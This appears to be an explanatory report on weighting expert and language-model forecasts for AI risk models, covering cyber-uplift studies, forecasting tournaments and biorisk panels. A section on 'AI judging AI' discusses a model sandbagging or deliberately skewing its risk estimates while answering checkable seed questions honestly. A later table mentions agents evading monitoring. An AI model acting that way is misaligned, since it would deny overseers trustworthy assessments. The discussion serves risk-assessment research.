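The researchers first used public data and case studies to estimate every input for a world without useful AI, and had a cybersecurity expert review the estimates. To test the review, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified, with the reasons rewritten to match. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the reviewer knew that some values might be false, and the "true" values were the researchers' own estimates. The researchers had raised one of the false values from 70% to 90%, and the reviewer said only that it felt "a little high".

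*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the uplift for only one type, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, twice. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. This takes weeks of part-time work, which helps explain why the other eight types of attack had no human panel.

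### Training without scoring

According to the methodology, the experts received advice on forecasting and "simple calibration exercises", and people with excellent forecasting records questioned their reasoning during the discussion. No score from the exercises affected the experts' weights. For each run, the computer simulation picked one of the nine experts at random, with equal probability.

This weights the experts' distributions equally. It has the advantage that each run uses a single expert's answers for every input, as one reviewer of the COSYMA nuclear study had wanted. This can matter much more here than it did in that study.

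Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of the four factors in the formula and another thinks it will change nothing. The first expects losses to rise 16-fold and the second expects them to stay the same, so their average forecast is 8.5 times current losses. Averaging their estimates for each factor first would give 1.5 per factor, and multiplying those would give a rise of only about fivefold.

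The same example shows why the missing scores are a serious gap. If the first expert had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected rise would be 2.5-fold instead of 8.5-fold. Multiplying the factors also multiplies the experts' disagreements, so the choice of weights matters more than it would for any one factor.

The nine experts disagreed widely, especially about quantities with no upper limit, such as how many groups would attack and how much damage they would do. Their disagreement about these quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. They disagreed less about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%.

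Instead of calibration, Murray and colleagues measured "coherence to consensus", the rank correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance of that expert's best guess from the group's average. The rationale is that experts whose estimates are far from their colleagues' should be less certain. The nine scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

Coherence is a poor substitute for a score on known answers, though low coherence may be a sign of overconfidence. On the nuclear dry deposition panel, where the group as a whole was wrong, the one good expert might well have scored badly on coherence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all nine of their experts might be far from the truth.

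Two experts gave answers that looked like clear mistakes. One expert's estimate of a quantity with AI was a third of the baseline without AI. The other gave the same estimates for every level of AI capability. Equal weighting gives such answers as much influence as any others.

### Simulated experts for the other attacks

For the remaining eight types of attack, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds. One cybersecurity specialist then checked the results for implausible values. In the instructions included in the methodology, the researchers warn the model that it has been overconfident in the past, and they could have used seed questions to measure how overconfident it was.

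To check the approach, Murray and colleagues had the simulated experts estimate the ransomware scenario too. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and at most 15% away, but their estimates of unbounded quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together, so if three quantities are each half as large, the total is one eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

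The simulated estimates implied that then-current AI would reduce the expected losses from two other types of attack, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One written reason was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But the ranges also affected the result, because the model tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

The analysts calculated the average of an unbounded quantity from its lowest value *a*, its most likely value *m* and its highest value *b*:

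average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.

Suppose the baseline's low, best and high estimates for some quantity are 1, 2 and 20, which have a weighted average of 4.8. If the model answers 1.5, 2.2 and 3, its best estimate is higher than the baseline's, but its weighted average is only 2.2. The estimated risk falls by more than half because the model left out the upper tail. An analyst who doesn't know whether the model's ranges are too narrow can't tell whether the risk is really lower.

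### Predicting the results of unseen AI systems

Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks on which researchers had already tested between 10 and 23 AI systems. They hid one result at a time, showed the rest to a panel of five simulated experts, and asked for the missing one. The models they mainly used were GPT-5.1, from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.1, from Anthropic:

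| Benchmark | Correlation with the true results (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error from guessing the mean of the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

These are good predictions. The panels also depended on the evidence they received. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. The negative values don't mean that the panels had things backwards. Leaving out a high result lowers the average of the rest, so anyone who guesses near that average will tend to guess low when the answer is high. (Cooke's objection to leaving out one seed at a time rests on a similar effect.)

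The ranges were much worse than the best guesses. They contained the true result in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The panels gave "plausible" ranges without stating a probability, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. But anyone who uses the ranges in a risk model has to interpret them somehow.

Suppose an analyst treated the panel's ranges as 90% ranges on 20 independent seed questions, with the misses split evenly above and below the ranges and the other answers split evenly around the medians. At 80% coverage, the panel would miss four answers and get a calibration score of 0.62. At 39%, it would miss about 12 and score roughly one in 700,000. A correlation of 0.97 could occur at either coverage level, because it doesn't depend on the ranges.

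Filling a gap in a table of results is also easier than estimating risk, because the panels could see how similar systems had scored on the same test. On CyberGym, the largest deviation was for a hidden system that had outscored every system the panel could see. Estimates of future AI risk always involve this difficulty, since they concern systems more capable than any for which there are results.

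### Rerunning the human studies

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the two cyber studies with simulated panels. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.1's by about 13. The two human groups differed from each other by about 17. Both models' estimates therefore agreed mainly with those of the experts who expected more uplift.

The largest gap was on the middle puzzle, where the models' estimates were 51% to 61% and the human groups' were 30% to 39%. Some human experts had said that this puzzle's long solving time exaggerated its difficulty. They seem to have discounted the official measure of difficulty, while the models may have relied on it.

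In the ransomware study, the models again came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. These are the second-round medians for the most capable level of AI:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group in a year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives a rough total of attacks. This total is six times the baseline for the human figures, about four times for GPT-5.1's, and nearly 80 times for Opus 4.1's. Both models listed much the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a limited market, so their written reasons do not explain the difference between their estimates.

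A badly worded question caused a third discrepancy. According to the instructions, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts estimated the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

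Discussion made this mistake worse on the Opus 4.1 panel. The one simulated expert with the right interpretation saw that it was an outlier and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. The $165,000 appeared only in the reasoning the model generated before answering, not in the panel's written reasons. A reviewer who checked only the written reasons would have missed the mistake, and for eight of the nine types of attack there was no human panel to reveal a discrepancy.

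The two simulated panels also answered the questions from the 2019 ice-sheet study, and their answers were weighted equally. For 2050 under the warmer scenario, their medians were about half the human experts' median. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 some observations from after 2018. Each ice sheet's contribution to sea level had departed from its earlier trend by at most 0.2 mm, well within the margin of error. The model's median for 2300 on the warmer path nevertheless fell from 118 cm to 94 cm. Lorenz and Fritz present this to show that estimates can be updated, and don't claim that the size of the change is right. The change looks far too large, because a few years of unremarkable measurements provide very little evidence about whether West Antarctica will pass a threshold in the next three centuries.

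### Why seeds are cheap for models

Experts' patience is the main limit on how many seed questions a human panel can be asked, but language models don't have this limit. In the tests on Cybench, GPT-5.1 cost about 14 cents per answer. At that price, the 1,546 judgements that Bolger and Rowe thought necessary to detect a small difference in calibration would cost about $210. Rerunning the whole ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1.

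An analyst could therefore score a model on hundreds of seeds, test it again whenever the developer updates it, and write separate seeds for each type of quantity, but good questions would be scarce. Hundreds of results from related AI systems on the same benchmark are not hundreds of independent pieces of evidence, because the same factors can affect many of them at once.

Asking one model to play more experts doesn't add much. In the ransomware rerun, estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after discussion. Estimates from the same character played by different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after discussion. Five characters played by one model are therefore closer to one expert asked five times than to a panel of five. A weighting scheme for language models should mainly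 compare the underlying models.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, do this for multiple-choice questions. Each model gives a probability for every possible answer. If *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer, its score *S* on a subject is the average of ln *p* over the seed questions in that subject. Its weight is

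*w* = *e*ˢ / (sum of *e*ˢ over all the models).

The quantity *e*ˢ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct answers. A model that assigns a probability of 80% to every correct answer therefore gets twice the weight of one that assigns 40%.

Zheng and Zhang call this Cooke-style weighting, but it differs considerably from the classical model. It has no calibration score, information score or cut-off, and it uses a scoring rule for single questions, which Cooke deliberately avoided for weighting. The weights are also much less extreme than the original ones on Montserrat.

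The test was at least out of sample. In each subject, 20% of the questions served as seeds and the rest as targets, and the researchers averaged the results over five random splits. The figures are the percentage of target questions that the pool answered correctly, on a well-known test called MMLU and a harder version called MMLU-Pro:

| Panel | Test | Equal weights | Weights from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
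| Three leading models | MMLU | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Three leading models | MMLU-Pro | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| Seven models of mixed quality | MMLU | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| Seven models of mixed quality | MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 87.8 |

Weighting helped most when the models differed in quality, and part of the benefit came from limiting the damage from weaker models. On MMLU-Pro, the best single model scored 88.0%, slightly more than the weighted pool of seven. Also on this test, the weighted pool was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, about the same as the equally weighted pool.

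With five seed questions per subject, the seven-model pool scored 85.9% on MMLU-Pro when each model had a separate weight for each subject, and 86.5% when each had a single weight based on all the subjects together. With 50 seeds per subject, the subject-specific weights were more accurate, scoring 87.4% compared with 86.8% for the single weights. An analyst with few seeds may therefore do better to combine related subjects than to set separate weights from a handful of questions each.

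The seed questions need to cover the subject that matters. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy on economics was then 67% with equal weights, 85% with a single weight per expert, and 89% with separate weights for each subject. Seed questions about biology or business could not have revealed the problem. Language models that do well on questions about existing benchmarks may likewise be badly wrong about criminals, and no benchmark question would expose it.

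### Memorised answers

Language models are trained on large amounts of published text, so a model may have memorized any seed answer that was public before its training ended. A facilitator can't easily check what a model has memorized.

Memorised answers inflate the score and can also make weighting look better than it is. MMLU has been public for years. If a model has memorised part of it, the model will do well on both the seed and target questions, and splitting them at random won't reveal this. The weights would then partly reflect memorisation, which doesn't help with questions that nobody has answered.

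Lorenz and Fritz checked in two ways whether the models were remembering scores from Cybench, some of whose results were public before the training of both main models ended. They first asked each model to recall the systems' scores with no other information. The average error was 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test, so memory alone can't explain the good predictions. Opus 4.1's error was still considerably lower than the 20 points from guessing the mean, so it may have remembered some scores, or it may just have known which systems were stronger.

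They then kept only the systems whose results had appeared after each model's training data ended. The errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. This second check is the more convincing one, and it suggests that language models should be tested without internet access and only on seed questions whose answers appeared after their training data ended. But a set that works for one model may be useless for its successor, so analysts would need a steady supply of new questions.

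### AI judging AI

Using AI to estimate the risk from AI can be circular. In the study of nine attack types, Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on Cybench helped define the level of "current" AI. The same model then estimated how much AI at that level would help attackers, so it was in effect estimating the danger of systems like itself. For eight of the nine types, the uplift estimates came only from this model.

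A model could be wrong about this without any bad intent. For example, if it overrates what AI can do, its estimates will be too high for every step of every attack, and the errors will multiply. Human panelists can share mistakes too, but nine people with different careers are less likely to share all their mistakes than five characters played by one model.

More worryingly, a model might deliberately understate the risk. Murray and colleagues warn that a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can on a capability test, would lead to underestimates in every risk model at once. If the same model also supplied the estimates, it could lower the estimated risk twice, through its benchmark score and through its judgement of what that score means.

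Seed questions would not reliably catch a capable model that deliberately skews its risk estimates, because it might recognise which questions have checkable answers and answer only those honestly. Human experts could do the same, but they would have to coordinate to shift a whole panel's estimate.

The cyber studies show no sign of a consistent bias of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower counts than the human experts, but Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave much higher ones, and GPT-5.1 was close to the humans. Differences this large are a practical problem because an analyst could get almost any answer by choosing the model.

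Analysts can reduce the risk by using models from several developers and excluding the model under assessment from the panel. They could also ask human experts a random sample of the target questions, without telling the models which ones. A consistent gap between the human and model estimates would be a reason to investigate, but it would not show who was right, since the human experts in these studies have no scores either.

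## Whether short-run forecasting accuracy identifies better AI risk estimates

Seed questions are useful only if people who do well on them also give better answers to the target questions. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a fairly direct way to examine this for AI, because the same people made short-run forecasts, which researchers could check within a few years, and estimated the risk of catastrophes by 2100.

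### The tournament and its scores

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants debated the questions in groups, then saw other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

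By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Institute scored the forecasts on these and published the main results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The paper reports differences in accuracy in standard deviations, so a forecaster one standard deviation above the median is more accurate than about 84% of participants. The tournament tests the idea behind seed questions but not Cooke's particular formula, because the Institute did not use the classical model's calibration and information scores.

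Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

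Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Cautious forecasters score well on seed questions like these, which is a problem if the target question is whether something unprecedented will happen.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. An analyst would therefore have gained much more by combining everyone's forecasts than by choosing the best group. Weighting individuals by accuracy might still have worked, but the published summary does not compare a weighted pool with the plain median. Researchers could test this by cross-validation on the 38 questions.

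### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The Institute also found little relationship between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views about long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A weak correlation between skill and beliefs could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or more to be distinguishable from chance. Scores on 38 questions also depend partly on luck. If luck accounted for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which the tournament would probably not have detected.

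The result suggests that weighting the participants by short-run accuracy would not have changed the central risk estimates much. In the ice-sheet study, by contrast, the experts who did well on the seed questions expected less sea-level rise than the others.

But the result doesn't show whether forecasters who are accurate in the short run are more likely to be right about 2100. Suppose three accurate forecasters put some risk at 2%, 3% and 4%, and three inaccurate ones put it at 0.1%, 3% and 30%. Both groups have a median of 3%, so accuracy doesn't help predict whether someone's estimate is high or low. If the best estimate given all the evidence is 3%, the accurate group is much closer to it. If it is 25%, the inaccurate forecaster who said 30% is closest. The tournament's data fit either case.

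Even a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and risk estimates would not have shown which estimates were better. If the accurate forecasters had all given low estimates, they might have been right, or they might have been good at predicting ordinary years but bad at imagining unusual ones.

Waiting until 2100 won't help much in identifying the better forecasts. Forecasts of 0.1% and 3% will both seem reasonable if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and there may be nobody left to score them if it does. The questions about 2030 will provide a more practical test, because researchers will be able to check whether the people who were accurate on questions about 2025 were also accurate about events eight years ahead. That would still leave seventy years untested, the same difficulty as with the ice sheets.

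### Four surprises about AI

Forecasters did much worse on AI than on the tournament as a whole. Three of the resolved questions were about scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard it reached in July 2025. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

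| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did so by less. The rule that Zheng and Zhang used for language models gives a rough idea of the weights these questions would have produced. It makes each group's weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities the group gave to the correct answers. That mean is 7.5% for the superforecasters and 21.2% for the experts, so the experts would get 74% of the weight.

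Another tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Weighting the two groups equally produces 5%, and giving experts 74% of the weight and superforecasters 26% produces 6.9%. Weighting by accuracy on the AI questions would therefore have favoured the people who expected AI to advance quickly.

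The strength of the evidence depends on whether the four questions are independent. If they are, the experts' probabilities, multiplied together, are about 65 times the superforecasters', so someone who began with equal trust in the two groups should end up trusting the experts 65 to 1. But all four outcomes happened largely because language models got better at reasoning faster than people expected. If the four questions provide only as much evidence as one, the ratio drops to about 3 to 1.

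The experts' advantage also disappears in another field. Both groups expected clean hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from air to develop faster than they did, and here the superforecasters were closer:

| | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

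In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. An analyst who had used only seed questions about climate technology would have given more weight to the superforecasters, even for estimates of AI risk.

AI questions are the more relevant seeds for AI risk, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. *AI Forecasting* (2023) reports that an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU had also been much too low. But in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were about right for two benchmarks, fairly close for two others, and 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, the set of security puzzles that Murray and colleagues used to estimate cyberattack risk. Someone's rank as an AI forecaster could therefore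 depend a good deal on which benchmarks the analyst picks.

### The virology test

Forecasts about biological weapons come closer to an AI risk model. In 2025, the Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

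The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found from April 2025 results that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it.

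This seed question is unusually useful in one respect, because the participants themselves had said that the answer matters to the risk. But nearly everyone on the panel made the same mistake, so the results are much better evidence about the panel as a whole than about which members to trust. The few who expected an early match may have understood AI better, or they may predict early dates for everything.

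The participants also thought that safeguards could offset most of the added risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against tricking models into giving dangerous help and a legal requirement for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The virology result can't be used to check these estimates.

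### A laboratory trial with the opposite surprise

Answering questions about experiments is easier than carrying them out. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the rest could also use language models from mid-2025. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that biologists commonly use in the laboratory.

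Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predict the share of each group that would complete all three tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
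| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. People had underestimated what AI could do on tests and then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. A good record on benchmark questions is therefore doubtful evidence of skill at estimating uplift.

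The percentages correspond to about five successes among 76 people and four among 77. If the true success rate with language models had been 10%, a trial of this size would have produced four or fewer successes about 11% of the time. Luck could therefore have affected the forecasters' ranking too, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups of forecasters.

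The researchers also checked whether accuracy on the trial was associated with particular beliefs about risk. They ranked the forecasters on 12 questions with known answers, using a scoring rule for quantiles that rewards forecasts for being both accurate and informative. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. An analyst who kept only these 15 would have excluded every virologist.

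Before the results came out, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the best 15 forecasters, the median was 0.18%. This difference is small compared with the overall disagreement, since the middle half of all 77 estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. As in the tournament, accuracy had little to do with which view people held.

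Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% overall and to 0.10% among the best 15. The estimates also moved closer together, but not necessarily because of the trial results, since the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions.

### The panel's forecasts so far

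The Institute also surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The surveys began in the summer of 2025, and the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), followed in November with forecasts from 339 experts. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Institute hopes to identify the members who best predict benchmark results and see what they believe about other topics. This would repeat the tournament's comparison using many more AI questions.

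Most of the panel's questions concern later years, but one was answered much sooner than the experts expected. They had estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027, 2030 and 2040, and gave it a 60% chance by 2040. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published the day before the announcement, reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

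Awarding the prize may take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends evaluating a proof slowly, so that mathematicians understand it as well as confirm that it is correct. If the panel's organisers wait for that evaluation, they may not formally score the forecasts until long after the event.

A second question, still open, is how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, an AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median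 forecast and was most of the increase that the other two groups expected by the end of the year.

A forecaster's score can also depend heavily on a question's wording. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who had expected governments to intervene soon got no credit for being right in substance.

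The same survey helps show how much risk estimates could improve with better forecasts of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If we ignore the cases in between, someone who accepts these figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should estimate the risk at 3.6%. Someone who gives it a 60% chance should estimate 6.8%, which is less than double, even though the chance of rapid progress has tripled.

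The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, a difference of more than 150-fold. Perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would probably leave most of this gap in place.

### Conditional trees

Researchers can choose questions about near-term events that would change people's long-run estimates, rather than use whatever questions are available. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. They asked each person for plausible events that would substantially change that estimate, and turned the answers into 75 questions that could eventually be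 checked. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or did not happen.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change the estimate. A simple way to measure this is the average size of the change:

value = *P*(*C*) × |*P*(*U*|*C*) − *P*(*U*)| + *P*(not *C*) × |*P*(*U*|not *C*) − *P*(*U*)|,

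where *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the near-term event.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 2% and thinks a warning event has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecaster will raise the estimate to 6.5%, and if not, lower it to 1.5%. The expected size of the change is 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 percentage points. For an event that would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected size is about 0.1 points.

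McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. They express each question's value as a percentage of the maximum possible value. The table compares their two highest-scoring questions with the best one from the platforms:

| Question | Percentage of the maximum |
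|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, movement, voting or other basic freedoms | 3.55% |
| Best question from the forecasting platforms | 0.28% |

The method found better questions, but even the best left most of the uncertainty unresolved. The ranking is also provisional because it comes from only eight forecasters, all relatively sceptical about AI risk. The interviewed experts cared more about whether developers had aligned advanced AI with human intentions, while the superforecasters put more emphasis on concrete harms.

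Answers to questions chosen this way change each person's estimate directly, whereas seed answers change how much weight each person gets. The same question can do both if the analyst also scores people's forecasts of whether the event would happen.

The direct approach works only if people later change their minds as they said they would, and the biological forecasts give some reason for doubt. In the 2025 survey, the median expert said that an AI match with top virologists would raise the annual epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. AI had already achieved this when Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel, yet that panel's median estimate was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. The two panels differed in composition, so this doesn't prove inconsistency. Asking the original participants again would be a better check.

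Conditional estimates also don't show what causes what. In Alexander's example, if a bad economy helps a party win an election, the economy may do badly after it wins even if its policies are harmless. Similarly, governments might require DNA screening because attacks had become more likely. The risk given screening could then be high even if screening works well.

### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions won't be answered in time for the answer to be useful. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the difficulty as slow feedback on accuracy and a lack of good substitutes for long-run outcomes. Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing answer with other people's forecasts. For example, an organiser might have two groups of capable forecasters study the same question, then reward each person for predicting the other group's median.

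If everyone expects the other group to weigh the evidence carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same. The tournament's organisers applied this idea on some questions by rewarding participants for predicting their peers' answers.

The weakness is that people can earn the reward by predicting a shared mistake. Someone who believes a risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 1% should answer 1%. The organiser therefore needs to ask separately what people believe, and only the prediction about the other group is scored.

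Skill at predicting colleagues' answers may also have little to do with knowledge of the subject. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts about computer systems that might have experiences, scored participants on how well they predicted their own group's answers. Their scores were largely unrelated to their views on the subject. According to the study, good predictors may have guessed who else was taking part, for example from knowing which institutions and communities the organisers had contacted.

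LEAP uses a related method for some of its questions because things such as artificial general intelligence have no agreed measure. The answer to such a question depends on whether most panel members eventually say that the thing exists. This gives a definite result, but forecasting what the panel will say differs from forecasting what will happen. The Institute had to revise its first LEAP results after readers pointed out a confusion of this kind, as the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* records.

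Using reciprocal forecasting scores as weights in an AI risk model would be risky. On the nuclear dry deposition panel, the highest scores would have gone to the experts who best predicted their colleagues' shared error.

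## Which questions could serve as seeds for frontier AI risk

An AI risk model combines several uncertain quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage each attack does. To weight experts by performance, an analyst needs seed questions about quantities similar to each of these. Insurers, police forces and AI developers already record data closely related to some of them, but others have no close equivalent.

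People usually check a risk model by comparing its predictions with events, as when an insurer tests a flood model against flood records. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* why this doesn't work for catastrophic risks from AI. Their September paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in fields such as AI safety and cybersecurity. Nobody can show that a model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the catastrophes in these models have not happened, and people build the models to help prevent them. Records of near misses are also poor.

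The workshop didn't resolve this problem, but Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model. For example, researchers can test an estimate of how much AI helps novice hackers against a randomised trial before adding the estimate to the model. The trial could also provide the answer to a seed question, but only if the analyst collected each expert's prediction before the result came out.

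### Seven quantities and who could supply the answers

A model of deliberate misuse needs the first six quantities below. A model of AI systems acting against their operators' wishes also needs the seventh.

| Quantity | Possible seed question | Who has the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of capable actors | How many ransomware groups will a security company count as active next quarter? | Security companies, police |
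| Attempts per year | How many ransomware attacks will businesses report to the police next quarter? | Police, insurers |
| Success at each step | In what share of authorised break-in tests did the testers gain administrator access? | Security testing companies |
| Uplift | How many more novices complete a task with a language model than without one? | Organisers of unpublished trials |
| Damage per event | What was the median payment on the claims an insurer closed last quarter? | Insurers |
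| Chance that safeguards fail | What share of a secret set of dangerous requests gets past a model's filters? | AI developers, outside testers |
| Chance of loss of control | In what share of test runs does an AI agent try to evade monitoring? | AI developers, outside testers |

Several of these seeds are about current crime, while the targets are about how AI will change it. Murray and colleagues ask experts estimating AI's effect on the number of attacks to consider how many more attacks existing criminals could attempt and how many less-skilled people would join them. An expert could know exactly how many ransomware groups exist today and still be badly wrong about both.

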